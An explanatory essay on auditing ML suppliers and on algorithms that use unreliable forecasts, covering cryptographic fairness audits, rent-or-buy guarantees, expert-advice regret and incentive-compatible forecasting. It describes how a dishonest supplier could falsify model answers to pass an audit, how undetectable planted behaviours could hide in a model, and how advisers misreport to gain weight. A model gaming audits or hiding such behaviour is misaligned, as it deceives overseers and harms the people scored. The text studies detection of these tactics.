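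A fairness audit is especially fragile because a few answers can change its result. If an auditor compares approval rates for 200 men and 200 women, each answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so two false answers could hide a one-point difference. Researchers have proposed two designs that make false answers easier to detect.

### Comparing the answers with the auditor's own data

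In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor collects cases whose correct answers it knows and sends them to the supplier. It then checks whether the groups receive favourable answers at similar rates, and whether the answers match the known outcomes about as often as a competent model's would. A supplier that alters its answers to make the groups look equal may lose so much accuracy that the auditor notices.

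The auditor's data must stay private, so a public data set is unsuitable. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a supplier can always pass both checks if it knows exactly which answers the auditor would find plausible. Privacy could be hard to achieve in lending, because a supplier that is also a credit bureau may already hold the repayment records the auditor wants to use.

The guarantee depends on how much the auditor's known outcomes differ between the groups and how much inaccuracy the auditor tolerates. If the outcomes don't differ, the chance of detection is zero, because altering answers towards equality doesn't make them less plausible. The chance rises to 100% when even the most accurate set of equal answers is at the limit of the auditor's tolerance. For cases in between, the researchers give a formula that treats every model within the limit as equally likely. They also assume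 that an honest supplier's model always falls within the limit.

The researchers tested the design by simulating audits of models that predicted employment from US census data or recognised features in photographs of celebrities. Without an effective check, a supplier could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then set the auditor's limit at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained, and varied the size of the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases.

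The amount a supplier could hide fell towards zero as the audit grew in one of the four settings shown, recognising whether someone was smiling. In the other three it did not, even with large audits. Smiling is easy to recognise, so competent models rarely disagree and the auditor can set a strict limit. Repayment is much harder to predict, so a dishonest credit-scoring supplier could probably still hide something under this design. A strict limit could also cause an honest supplier with a slightly worse model to fail.

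### Hiding which answers will count

A design published in August 2026 relies less on the auditor's data and more on cryptography. It appears in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), and works like this:

1. The auditor and the supplier agree on a large set of cases that resembles the real population.
2. The supplier answers all of them and commits to its answers by sending the auditor a fingerprint of them.
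3. The auditor picks some of the cases at random and retrieves only those answers. A technique called private information retrieval stops the supplier from learning which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the difference between the groups and compares some of the answers with control cases, whose true answers it obtained elsewhere, such as through the supplier's ordinary customer service.

The supplier can no longer alter only the answers that count. To be confident of passing, it would have to alter answers across the whole set, and by more than the difference it wants to hide, because the auditor's random sample might look worse than the full set. If a share s of the answers is false and the auditor has k control cases, each with a probability q of going unrecognised by the supplier, the chance of detecting at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − qs)^k.

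The researchers calculated this chance for a supplier trying to hide half of the difference between two groups. The table shows three of their seven scenarios, with 50 control cases that each had an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

| Data and groups | True difference | False answers: ordinary audit | False answers: hidden selection | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 2.8 points | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% → 36% |
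| Reoffending scores, by race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% → 90% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 0.8 points | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% → 2.8% |

The chance roughly doubles at low detection rates because the share of false answers doubles. In the credit card data, the supplier has to falsify four times as many answers in a set twice as large. Simply adding more cases to the set would raise the number of false answers but not their share, so a control case would be no more likely to reveal one.

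Godinot and colleagues prove that these numbers of false answers would be enough for a dishonest supplier to pass with a chosen probability. They describe the numbers as the effort such a supplier must make, but their theorem does not rule out passing with fewer. The detection rates in the table could therefore be too high for a supplier willing to take a greater risk of failing.

The cryptography is fast. After some preparation, retrieving an answer from a 128 KiB database, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, took 1.1 milliseconds. The supplier doesn't have to change or reveal its model, but it must cooperate and answer many more cases than the auditor will count. The design works poorly when one group is small, as in the hate speech data, so the auditor should make sure both groups are well represented.

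Good control cases may be the hardest thing to obtain. In lending, they could come from the lender's records, which include the score the supplier sent for each past applicant. If the supplier gives the auditor a different score for the same person, data and model version, it needs to explain the difference. The auditor would need to mix these past applicants with other people so that the supplier could not tell which were the controls.

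Even with a 36% chance of detection, a dishonest supplier is more likely to escape than to be caught. If the supplier keeps whatever it gained by cheating, the fine must be at least 2.7 times that gain to make cheating unprofitable on average. With the ordinary audit's 20% chance of detection, the fine must be about five times the gain. A better test therefore lets a regulator deter cheating with a smaller penalty, but a test without any penalty would deter very little.

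### Faults that random tests miss

A model from an honest supplier can also have faults that a test is unlikely to reach. If a model badly misjudges one applicant in 10,000, a random test of 2,400 applicants has about a 21% chance of including at least one of them. An auditor who suspects a particular problem can search for it, for example by testing the model on applicants with no borrowing history, but nobody can test every possible combination of inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can also contain planted behaviours that no efficient test can find.

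A lender that doesn't trust its supplier needs protection against faults that tests miss. Records of scores and model versions help the lender find the people affected, and liability gives the supplier a reason to look for hidden faults itself. The lender can also limit the harm from a bad score by having a loan officer decide cases near the cutoff without seeing the score, or by using software that tests advice during use and stops following it when it performs badly.

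## What does a worst-case guarantee promise?

The firm that needs servers for a project of unknown length can limit its losses from a bad forecast without knowing anything about the forecaster. It can use a decision rule whose cost stays within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost, however long the project lasts and whatever the forecast was. Computer scientists call this multiple the competitive ratio. They find it by dividing the rule's cost by the cost of the best choice made with full knowledge of the future, and taking the worst case. With a ratio of 2, the firm never pays more than twice what it would have paid if it had known the project's length.

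Renting still costs 1 a day. Let B be the price of buying. The lowest possible cost is then the smaller of B and the number of days.

### Renting or buying without a forecast

A firm with no forecast can only pick a day t in advance and buy the servers then if the project is still running. In the worst case, the project ends that same day, and the firm has paid t − 1 in rent plus B for servers it uses for one day.

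If t is no later than B, renting throughout would have cost t. The ratio is (t − 1 + B)/t, or 1 + (B − 1)/t, which falls as t rises and reaches 2 − 1/B at t = B. If t is later than B, the firm should have bought at the start for B, and the ratio (t − 1 + B)/B is at least 2. Renting for B − 1 days and buying on day B therefore has the lowest worst-case ratio of any deterministic rule (one that leaves nothing to chance). With B = 100, that ratio is 1.99.

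### What blind trust can cost

A firm that fully trusts its forecast buys on day one if the forecast is B days or more, and otherwise rents for as long as the project lasts. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, shows that this firm pays at most the lowest possible cost plus the forecast's error in days. If the forecast is exactly right, the firm pays the lowest possible cost.

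But the error can be any size. Princeton University's *Algorithms with Predictions* (2025), a lecture for computer science students, uses a forecast of one day to show this. If the firm keeps renting and the project runs for 10,000 days, it pays 10,000 in rent when buying would have cost 100, and a longer project would make the ratio worse. The opposite mistake is limited, because a firm that buys on day one pays, at worst, 100 instead of 1, when the project ends that same day. A safe rule must therefore make the firm buy eventually, even if the forecast was short.

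### A rule that trusts the forecast partway

Kumar and colleagues' rule has a trust parameter λ, a number between 0 and 1 that the firm sets before the project starts:

- If the forecast is at least B days, buy at the start of day λB.
- If the forecast is shorter, buy at the start of day B/λ.

Both days are rounded up to whole numbers. A smaller λ means more trust in the forecast, because the firm buys sooner after a long forecast and waits longer after a short one. At λ = 1, it buys on day B whatever the forecast.

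Consistency is the competitive ratio when the forecast is exactly right. If the project lasts fewer than B days, the firm rents throughout, which is the cheapest choice. If it lasts B days or more, the firm pays λB − 1 in rent and then B to buy, whereas buying at once would have cost B. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + λ.

Robustness is the competitive ratio that holds however wrong the forecast is. After a long forecast, the worst project ends on day λB, just after the firm has bought. The firm pays almost λB + B when renting would have cost λB, so the ratio is just under 1 + 1/λ. After a short forecast, the worst project is still running on day B/λ, when the firm buys. The firm pays almost B/λ + B when buying at the start would have cost B, so the ratio is again just under 1 + 1/λ.

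With B = 100, the limits are:

| Trust in the forecast | Buys after a forecast of 100 days or more | Buys after a shorter forecast | Highest ratio, exact forecast | Highest ratio, any forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 1) | Day 100 | Day 100 | 2 | 2 |
| λ = 0.5 | Day 50 | Day 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| λ = 0.1 | Day 10 | Day 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Blind trust | Day 1 | Never | 1 | No limit |

The guarantee protects the firm much better from extreme errors than from moderate ones. When the forecast was 20 days and the project ran for 300, blind trust cost the firm 300. The rule with λ = 0.5 would have cost 299, only 1 less. If the project runs for 3,000 days, blind trust costs 3,000 and the rule still costs 299. A firm that ignored the forecast would have paid 199 in both cases. A firm that uses a forecast therefore accepts a higher worst-case cost than it could have had without one.

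### Why the firm cannot have both

No deterministic rule can avoid this trade-off. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) gives a short proof, which also appears in two earlier papers. Suppose a firm insists on a consistency of 1 + λ and receives a forecast that the project will run very long. If the forecast is right, the lowest possible cost is B, so the firm may spend at most (1 + λ)B and must buy by about day λB. If the forecast is wrong and the project ends on the day the firm buys, the firm pays about λB + B when renting throughout would have cost about λB, a ratio close to 1 + 1/λ.

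For B = 100, the exact version of this argument gives a worst case of at least 2.94 at λ = 0.5 and at least 10 at λ = 0.1. These bounds approach 3 and 11 as B grows. The proof holds however good the forecaster is, so an audit can give the firm a reason to choose a different λ, but it cannot make a better pair of guarantees available.

The firm can get a better trade-off by picking its buying day at random. Without a forecast, this lowers the best ratio from 2 to about 1.58 on average. With a forecast, Wei and Zhang proved that a random rule with robustness γ must have a consistency of at least γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)). For a robustness of 3, this bound is about 1.22, compared with a consistency of 1.5 for a fixed buying day. A random rule from Kumar and colleagues comes close to the bound when B is large.

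These figures are averages over the firm's random choices, so they may offer little reassurance to a firm with a single project. With B = 100 and λ = 0.4, a firm that receives a long forecast picks a day from 1 to 40 and has about a 2% chance of buying on day one. If it does and the project ends that day, the firm pays 100 times what it needed to. The proof also needs checking, since the 2018 version of the paper claimed slightly stronger robustness for the random rule than was correct.

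In some problems, protection sacrifices much less performance. The Princeton lecture describes searching a sorted list of 1,000 entries with a predictor that guesses where the entry is. The software starts at the guess, moves away from it in steps that double in size until it has passed the entry, and then searches between the last two places it checked. If the guess is 8 places off, this takes about 6 comparisons instead of the usual 10. The worst guess raises the number to about 20 at most.

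### When the forecast is nearly right

Few forecasts are exactly right, so a firm also needs to know what happens when the error is small. A smoothness guarantee states how the limit rises with the error. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, proved that the rule's ratio is at most

1 + λ + (1 + λ) × (error in days) / (lowest possible cost)

and Kumar and colleagues' limit of 1 + 1/λ still applies if that is lower. Suppose λ = 0.5, the forecast is 110 days and the project lasts 90. The formula gives a limit of 1.5 + 1.5 × 20/90, or 1.83. The firm buys on day 50 and pays 149 instead of 90, a ratio of 1.66.

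A rule can have the best possible consistency and robustness and still lack smoothness. Benomar and Perchet show this for a seller who receives offers one at a time, must accept or refuse each immediately, and has a forecast of the highest offer. If offers range from $1 to $100, one setting of the best known rule guarantees the seller 20% of the highest offer when the forecast is exact and 5% however wrong it is. With a forecast of $20, the seller accepts the first offer of at least $20. If the highest offer turns out to be $19.99, the seller refuses it and may have to take a final offer of $1, so a forecast error of one cent reduces the guarantee from 20% to 5%.

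Researchers call such a rule brittle. Benomar and Perchet make it less brittle by choosing the seller's minimum price at random from a range below $20. At one setting, the guarantee then declines gradually as the error grows, but it starts lower, at an average of about 12.6% for an exact forecast, and its worst case is about 3.2%. A firm choosing between rules should therefore check how each performs with a small error, because consistency measures performance only for an exact forecast, which the firm will almost never receive.

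### Following advice on the toss of a coin

Zhao and colleagues point out that a firm puts no limit on its average loss if it tosses a coin at the start to choose between blind trust and a safe rule. Even if the chance of trusting blindly is only 1%, the average includes 1% of a rent bill that can grow without limit.

*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) instead randomizes each decision and restricts what the advice can make the system do. The method, "drop or trust blindly", starts from an existing algorithm that uses no predictions. At each step, an adviser recommends an action. With probability τ the system takes that action, provided the original algorithm might also have taken it. Otherwise the original algorithm chooses. A larger τ means more trust in the advice, unlike a larger λ, which means less.

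One example is a server with room for k pages in its fast memory. When someone requests a page that is not there, the server must fetch it and remove another to make room. The aim is to make as few fetches as possible. A well-known algorithm marks each page when someone requests it, removes unmarked pages at random, and clears the marks once every page in fast memory has one. An adviser could do better by recommending that the server remove the page that nobody will need for the longest time. The server ignores the advice if the recommended page is marked, so even a malicious adviser can pick only pages that the original algorithm might have removed.

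Dallot and colleagues prove that the system's ratio is at most 2/τ when all the advice is good and 2H/(1 − τ) when all of it is bad, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For 1,000 pages, H is about 7.5, so the original algorithm's limit is about 15. With τ = 0.5, the limit falls to 4 for good advice and rises to 30 for bad advice. If each recommendation has a 20% chance of being bad, the limit is 5. The guarantee also includes a fixed allowance of up to 2,000 extra fetches, which matters little over millions of requests.

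These limits hold for any stretch of requests as well as for the whole sequence. If an operator notices that the adviser has become less reliable, it can lower τ and know which guarantee applies from then on. But the limit of 5 assumes that the adviser's errors are independent, and an outdated predictor may give bad advice many times in a row.

The researchers say their method suits long sequences of decisions better than a single choice, such as whether to rent or buy. The method would also be hard to defend in lending, where two identical applicants could receive different answers because of a coin toss.

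### Testing advice on early arrivals

A system that makes many decisions can use the first few to test whether the advice is good. *Online bipartite matching with imperfect advice* (Choo, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm called TestAndMatch that does this for problems such as online advertising. Suppose 10,000 advertisers have each paid a website to show one advertisement, and 10,000 visitors will arrive. Each visitor suits only some advertisers, and as each visitor arrives, the site must immediately choose one of those advertisers or show nothing.

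The site wants as many matches as possible, so the ratio is now its share of the best possible total, and higher is better. If visitors arrive in random order, the best known algorithm without a forecast guarantees 69.6%. TestAndMatch uses that algorithm as its safe rule and works like this:

1. The site obtains a forecast of how many visitors of each type will come, where a visitor's type is the set of advertisers they suit. It works out the best matching plan for that forecast.
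2. It follows the plan for the early visitors and records their types.
3. From these records it estimates the distance between the real mix of visitors and the forecast. The distance is the sum, over all types, of the differences between the real and forecast shares.
4. If the distance is small enough, the site keeps following the plan. Otherwise it uses the safe rule for everyone who is still to come.

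Suppose the plan would match all 10,000 advertisers. Each visitor of the wrong type loses the site at most one match but adds to the distance twice, because one type has a visitor too few and another has one too many. The fraction of matches lost is therefore at most half the distance. At a distance of 0.2, the site still makes at least 90% of the matches. The plan beats the safe rule's 69.6% as long as the distance is below 2 × (1 − 0.696), or 0.608. The site sets its cutoff slightly lower because its estimate of the distance may be off.

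With a perfect forecast, the site then gets every match. If the test uses 5% of the visitors and the forecast fails, the site is guaranteed 95% of 69.6%, or about 66%. The test also has a small chance of being wrong, which the site sets in advance. This is a much better trade-off than the server firm's, because visitors arrive in random order, so the early ones resemble the later ones.

If visitors do not arrive in random order, a site that makes every possible match when the forecast is right can do worse when it is wrong than if it had ignored forecasts. Suppose each of the first 5,000 visitors suits two advertisers, a different pair each time. Each of the last 5,000 suits only one advertiser, either always the first of a pair or always the second, and the forecast predicts which. To make all 10,000 matches when the forecast is right, the site must save the advertisers it predicts the later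 visitors will need. If the forecast is wrong, the site can match none of the later visitors and makes only half the matches. No test could have detected the error in time, because the first 5,000 visitors look the same either way. An algorithm that ignores forecasts guarantees about 63% of the possible matches in any order.

TestAndMatch may also be hard to use in practice. If there are many types of visitor, the test may need more visitors than will ever come, in which case the site will always fall back on the safe rule. Choo and colleagues suggest grouping similar types to reduce the number of types. They knew of no ready-made software for the statistical test in their proof and used a simpler test in their experiments.

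A visitor's type is available to the website immediately, but a lender that tested a score this way would make thousands more decisions before learning which early borrowers defaulted. Zhao and colleagues note more generally that outcomes arriving late can support later analysis but cannot guide decisions in the meantime.

### Following many advisers at once

A system with several advisers can keep comparing them and rely more on those that have done well. Suppose a cloud operator decides every hour whether to start an extra server, and ten forecasters each recommend yes or no. The operator sees the real demand afterwards, whatever it decided, so it can tell which forecasters were wrong.

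The standard method gives every adviser a weight of 1 at the start. Each hour the operator picks one adviser at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follows that adviser's recommendation. The operator then multiplies each wrong adviser's weight by e^(−a), where a is a small positive number, so an adviser that makes many errors soon has little influence.

Regret measures how much worse the system does over time than the best single adviser it could have followed. In their university lecture notes *Online Learning*, Li, Yang and Zhou (2018) derive a limit on regret by tracking the total weight of all the advisers. Suppose there are d advisers and n decisions. Let L be the system's expected number of errors and L* the best adviser's number of errors.

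The best adviser ends with a weight of e^(−aL*), so the total weight cannot be lower than that. The total also has an upper limit. It starts at d, and each hour it shrinks according to the share of weight held by advisers that were wrong, which is also the system's chance of making an error. A standard inequality then shows that the final total is at most d × e^(−aL + na²/8). Combining the two limits gives

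L − L* ≤ (ln d)/a + na/8

If a is too small, the system takes too long to abandon bad advisers, and the first term is large. If a is too large, it overreacts to an adviser's bad luck, and the second term is large. The best choice is a = √(8 ln d / n), which gives

regret ≤ √(n ln d / 2)

With 10 advisers and 10,000 decisions, a is about 0.043, so each error reduces an adviser's weight by about 4%. The regret is at most √(10,000 × 2.303 / 2), or about 107 errors. If the best adviser is wrong 30% of the time, it makes 3,000 errors, and the operator can expect at most 3,107, or about 31%. This limit applies to the average over the operator's random picks. To be 99% sure, the operator must allow for about 152 more errors, which raises the limit to 32.6%.

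The system thus comes close to the best adviser, even though no one knows in advance which adviser that is. But 31% may still be a terrible error rate, and the guarantee does not ensure a lower one if every adviser is poor. Ten forecasters that all rely on the same faulty data could all be wrong at the same time, and the regret could still be close to zero.

The guarantee is also weak when there are few decisions. Over 100 decisions, the limit is about 11 extra errors, which adds up to 11 percentage points to the error rate, compared with 0.1 points over a million decisions. The limit grows slowly with the number of advisers. For 10,000 decisions, it rises from 107 extra errors with 10 advisers to 186 with 1,000.

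The random picks are essential when the operator must choose yes or no. Suppose one adviser always recommends yes and another always recommends no. If the operator's method involved no randomness, someone who knew it could arrange the outcomes so that every decision was wrong. The operator would make 10,000 errors in 10,000 decisions, while one of the two advisers would make at most 5,000. If the advice is a number, such as a demand forecast, the operator can often use the weighted average instead of picking at random.

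Li and colleagues also state that no method can improve on this limit for every number of advisers and decisions. A better limit may exist for a particular number of advisers. To find it, mathematicians look for the pattern of adviser errors that would do the most damage to even the best possible system. They know such a pattern for up to five advisers, and it depends only on how the advisers currently rank. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) proves that no single pattern of this kind is always the worst for six or more. The exact worst case for our operator's ten advisers is therefore unknown.

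A limit on regret does not by itself give a competitive ratio. If every adviser recommends renting for ever, a firm that follows the best of them still has no limit on its rent. Zhao and colleagues explain that a system can gain robustness by including a safe rule among its advisers. For this to work, the system must weight its advisers using losses that reflect its real costs, and it must account for the cost of switching between advisers.

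The method also requires the system to learn, after each decision, how every adviser would have done. The cloud operator can do this because it sees the demand whether or not it started the extra server. Our lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so if the ten advisers were credit scores, the limit of 107 extra errors would not apply to its lending decisions.

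## What does a worst-case guarantee leave for auditors?

If a firm's costs are proven to stay under a limit however bad its forecast is, the firm might ask why it should pay anyone to audit the forecaster. The limit holds for every possible forecast, whatever its source, including a stale one, one from software with two formulas swapped, and one from a supplier that lies. An audit offers less certainty, because the auditor can only sample past forecasts and the next one may be worse.

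*Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2023) studies how to use AI models that come with no evidence of their accuracy. An operator makes a series of decisions, such as how many servers to run each hour, and incurs an extra cost whenever it changes course. An AI model suggests each decision, and the paper assumes nothing about how good the suggestions are. When each decision is a single number and the costs are convex (each further step away from the best choice adds at least as much cost as the last), one of the paper's algorithms can guarantee a total cost of at most 1.5 times the lowest possible if the suggestions are perfect, and at most 15 times however bad they are.

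The argument works for an operator that bears all its own losses, has counted them all and could survive the worst case. But few operators could easily absorb a bill 15 times higher than necessary, and the proof doesn't establish how often that would happen.

Auditors also have to check that the proof's assumptions hold. In the general version of the problem, Rutten and colleagues assume that the cost of a change behaves like a distance. They prove that if the cost instead grows with the square of the change, so that switching ten servers costs 100 times as much as switching one, no algorithm can both benefit properly from good suggestions and limit the damage from bad ones. An operator that never measured its switching costs can't know whether it has a guarantee.

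### Using an audit to choose λ

The rule for renting or buying servers has a limit of 1 + λ when the forecast is exact and 1 + 1/λ whatever the forecast. Suppose an audit finds that the forecast is exact with probability p, which is at least 1/2, and could be anything the rest of the time. Averaging the two limits gives

p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)(1 + 1/λ) = 1 + pλ + (1 − p)/λ

Reducing λ makes the second term smaller and the third larger. The total is lowest when these two terms are equal, at λ = √((1 − p)/p), where it is 1 + 2√(p(1 − p)). *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the same calculation. If the forecast is exact less than half the time, this method sets λ to 1 and ignores the forecast.

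| Exact forecasts | Best λ | Averaged limit | Limit for any one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 99% | 0.1 | about 1.2 | about 11 |

These figures are only an illustration. They average two upper limits, so the firm's real average could be much lower. They also average ratios instead of money, so a five-day project counts as much as a 300-day one.

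Suppose the supplier claims its forecast is exact 99% of the time and the firm sets λ to 0.1, but the true figure is 80%. The averaged limit is then 1 + 0.08 + 2, or 3.08. If the firm had ignored the forecast, its limit would have been 2. At λ = 0.1, the forecast must be exact about 91% of the time for the averaged limit to match that. An audit that catches an inflated accuracy claim can therefore be very useful even to a firm that already has a guarantee.

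The audit does not need to be very precise at moderate levels of trust. If 80 of 100 past forecasts were exact, the true share is probably between 72% and 88%. Across that range, the averaged limit is between 1.68 and 1.92 when λ is 0.5. The auditor can also count some inexact forecasts as correct, because the limit of 1 + λ holds whenever the forecast and the project fall on the same side of 100 days. For example, a forecast of 200 days for a project that lasted 300 counts as a success.

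The audit can also improve the rule itself. When the forecast is shorter than 100 days, Sun and colleagues' redesigned rule buys on day 100, whatever λ would have been. If the forecast is exact 80% of the time, the averaged limit is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.2 instead of 1.8. The original rule with λ = 0.5 would wait until day 200, which gains nothing when the forecast is exact because the project has already ended. (Waiting does help if a project forecast at 99 days lasts 101.)

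Extra accuracy helps more when a forecast is already accurate. Going from 50% to 60% lowers the averaged limit only from 2 to 1.98, while going from 90% to 99% lowers it from 1.6 to 1.2. Yoshinaga and Kawase (2026), in *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio*, prove that for the best achievable averaged limit, each extra point of accuracy always helps at least as much as the one before. For renting or buying, they also show how to calculate the lowest accuracy at which a forecast helps, provided that it gives a single range of days. A firm can also calculate the accuracy it needs to reach a target limit. This second calculation accepts several ranges, one inside another, so an auditor could report that half of projects end within ten days of the forecast and 80% within 30 days.

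A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a forecaster is nearly sure about one project and guessing about another. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) uses a forecaster that states the probability v that a project will last more than 100 days. The forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the projects given a 90% probability last that long. The paper's rule is to buy after 100 × √((1 − v + α)/(v + α)) days if v is high enough (above 80% for a perfectly calibrated forecaster), and after 100 days otherwise. Here α is the largest gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which an auditor can estimate.

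When the stated probability is 90% and α is zero, the firm buys after about 33 days and the average ratio is at most 1.6. If α is five percentage points, it buys after about 40 days and the limit rises to about 1.85. Measuring the observed frequency to within five points takes about 140 past forecasts of 90%. The value of α also determines the worst-case ratio, which is about 5.6 when α is five points but has no limit when α is zero, so a firm that accepts a supplier's claim of perfect calibration gives up its protection against a bad forecast.

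### Who should choose λ when others pay?

Sun and colleagues note that algorithms of this kind usually let the user choose λ, because the designer doesn't know how good the forecasts are. That is reasonable when the user pays for the mistakes. But suppose the server firm runs projects for hundreds of clients and passes the server costs on to them. If the forecasts are right 99% of the time, the firm would pick λ = 0.1 to get the lowest average cost. A client with a single project might care far more about the small chance of paying 11 times as much as necessary.

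The clients could instead agree a cap on the worst case and let the firm choose λ within it. A cap of 3 means that λ must be at least 0.5. At λ = 0.5, with 99% accurate forecasts, the averaged limit rises from 1.2 to about 1.52, so both sides can see the effect of the cap. Neither side should set λ alone, because a client who gets no share of the savings from good forecasts will want λ = 1, and a firm that bears none of the losses will want it close to zero.

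Where the people affected have no contract, as with our lender's applicants, a regulator would have to set the cap. The firm's records should show who chose λ, when and on what evidence, as a lender's records should for its cutoff. US guidance on bank models recommends having experts who can get a model changed, and they would naturally challenge λ.

### Costs that the limit leaves out

A competitive ratio covers only the costs in its formula. A lender that counted only losses from default, for example, could minimize its total cost by refusing every applicant. The auditor has to ask whether the formula includes the harms that matter, since a mathematician checking the proof has no reason to.

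The guarantee usually leaves out the price of the forecast too. Zhao and colleagues propose adding it to the algorithm's cost before calculating the ratio. Suppose the server firm pays 10 for its forecast and sets λ to 0.5, which should keep its costs within three times the minimum. If the project ends after one day, the firm has paid 1 in rent and 10 for the forecast, 11 times what it needed to spend. For a large project, the 10 hardly matters. The cost of an audit should be added as well, and for a firm with a few short projects it could exceed what the forecast saves.

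Decisions can also change the data behind later forecasts. Suppose a website's forecaster learns from the number of visitors served. One low forecast leaves the site with too few servers, slow pages drive visitors away, and the next forecast is even lower. The guarantee compares the site's costs with the lowest possible cost of serving the visitors who came. The site could therefore stay within the guaranteed limit every hour while losing most of its visitors. To notice this, an auditor would need evidence from outside the system, such as a trial period with spare servers.

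### The best candidate can have no chance

Even with a limit on total loss, the same people can bear the loss every time. *Fair Secretaries with Unfair Predictions* (Balkanski, Ma and Maggiori, 2024) shows this for an employer that interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer starts with a prediction of each candidate's value and learns the true value at the interview.

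An algorithm by Kaito Fujii and Yuichi Yoshida hires the candidate with the highest prediction unless it finds a prediction that was wrong by more than 64.6%, in which case it stops using predictions. Suppose Anna's true value is 1.1 and Ben's is 1.0. The predictions are 1.1 for Anna, which is exactly right, and 1.2 for Ben, which is 20% too high. That error is too small to make the algorithm switch, so it hires Ben whatever order they arrive in, and Anna has no chance of being hired even though she is the better candidate. The employer gets 91% of the best candidate's value, which is more than the 67% the algorithm guarantees on average when errors are at most 20%.

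Balkanski and colleagues designed an algorithm that hires the best candidate with probability at least 1/16, however biased the predictions are. The algorithm may pass over the candidate with the highest prediction if someone still to come has a high enough prediction to serve as a fallback. This gives the best candidate a chance of being hired without risking a hire of much lower value. With only two candidates, as in our example, Anna's chance is at least 1/4.

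The employer gives up some of its guarantee in return. With errors of up to 20%, the proven minimum falls from 67% to 20% of the best value. The loss seems much smaller in practice. In simulations with 100 candidates, the new algorithm was at or near the top on both value and fairness. When the candidates were almost equally good and the predictions were no help in telling them apart, it hired the best one about 37% of the time, compared with about 1% for the older algorithm.

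The guarantee provides a narrow kind of fairness. A chance of 1/16 is small, and no algorithm that always picks the best candidate when predictions are perfect can guarantee much more than 1/3. The proof assumes that the interview reveals a candidate's true value, so it wouldn't hold if the interviewer were biased. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that different groups, such as men and women, have similar chances. An auditor would still have to compare outcomes between groups, as the auditors of Barcelona's employment agency did.

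### Advisers who misreport to gain influence

A limit on regret ensures that a system following several advisers performs nearly as well as the best of them, but that performance is measured by what the advisers report. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) shows why an adviser that wants more weight might not report what it believes. Suppose the system reduces each adviser's weight in proportion to the gap between its stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An adviser that believes the probability is 49% expects a gap of 0.4998 if it reports 49% and 0.49 if it reports 0%, so it reports 0% to keep more weight.

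Suppose a second adviser is certain that the event will happen and reports 100%. The two advisers' beliefs average 74.5%, but the system receives reports of 0% and 100%, which average 50%. Its regret could be low when measured against these reports, even though it never received the first adviser's actual belief.

Penalising the square of the gap removes this temptation. The first adviser then expects a penalty of about 0.25 for reporting 49% and 0.49 for reporting zero. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that under the standard method with squared penalties, each adviser does best by reporting what it believes, provided it cares about its own weight and not its share of the total. But if the system's real losses depend on the unsquared gap, they show that no natural method can bring average regret down to zero. Their best randomised method may lose up to 2.62 times as much as the best adviser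 in the long run.

Advisers usually care about their share of the total weight, because it determines how often the system follows them. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that squared penalties are not enough to keep such advisers honest. Suppose one adviser believes the probability is 50% and two rivals have both reported zero. If the event happens, the rivals lose a lot of weight, so any weight the first adviser keeps is a larger share of the total. It therefore gains by reporting slightly more than 50%. The gain may be tiny. If a penalty of 1 cuts an adviser's weight by 30%, reporting 53% raises its expected share from 35.704% to 35.708%. A commercial supplier might not bother, but the ordinary guarantee doesn't rule this out.

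Freeman and colleagues solve this by changing each adviser's share according to how its penalty compares with the weighted average penalty. The shares always add up to 1, so the system never has to do the rescaling that tempted advisers to misreport. Their regret limit is 2√(n ln d) for n decisions and d advisers. With 10,000 decisions and ten advisers, the limit is about 303 extra errors, compared with 107 for the standard method. In tests on forecasts from a public prediction contest, the two methods had almost the same regret, so encouraging honesty may add few errors in practice.

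This remedy assumes that advisers think only about their influence on the next decision. A supplier with a five-year contract would plan further ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first method that keeps such advisers honest while average regret shrinks towards zero. For every past event, the method picks one adviser at random and may give it a penalty point, with a higher chance if its forecast was worse. The system then follows the adviser with the fewest points. The proof assumes that advisers believe the events are independent. The limit on regret also grows faster with the number of advisers, d, roughly as √d instead of √(ln d). For 1,000 advisers, those factors are about 32 and 2.6.

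Ensuring that advisers report honestly weakens the regret guarantee more when the system sees only the report of the adviser it chose. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) notes that Freeman and colleagues' method for this case has a regret bound that grows as n^(2/3), while methods that assume honest advisers can achieve √n.

None of these methods deals with an adviser that has a stake in the decision. If a supplier earns a fee for each approved loan, it may accept less influence later in exchange for more approvals now. An auditor would have to read the supplier's contract to learn about the fee.

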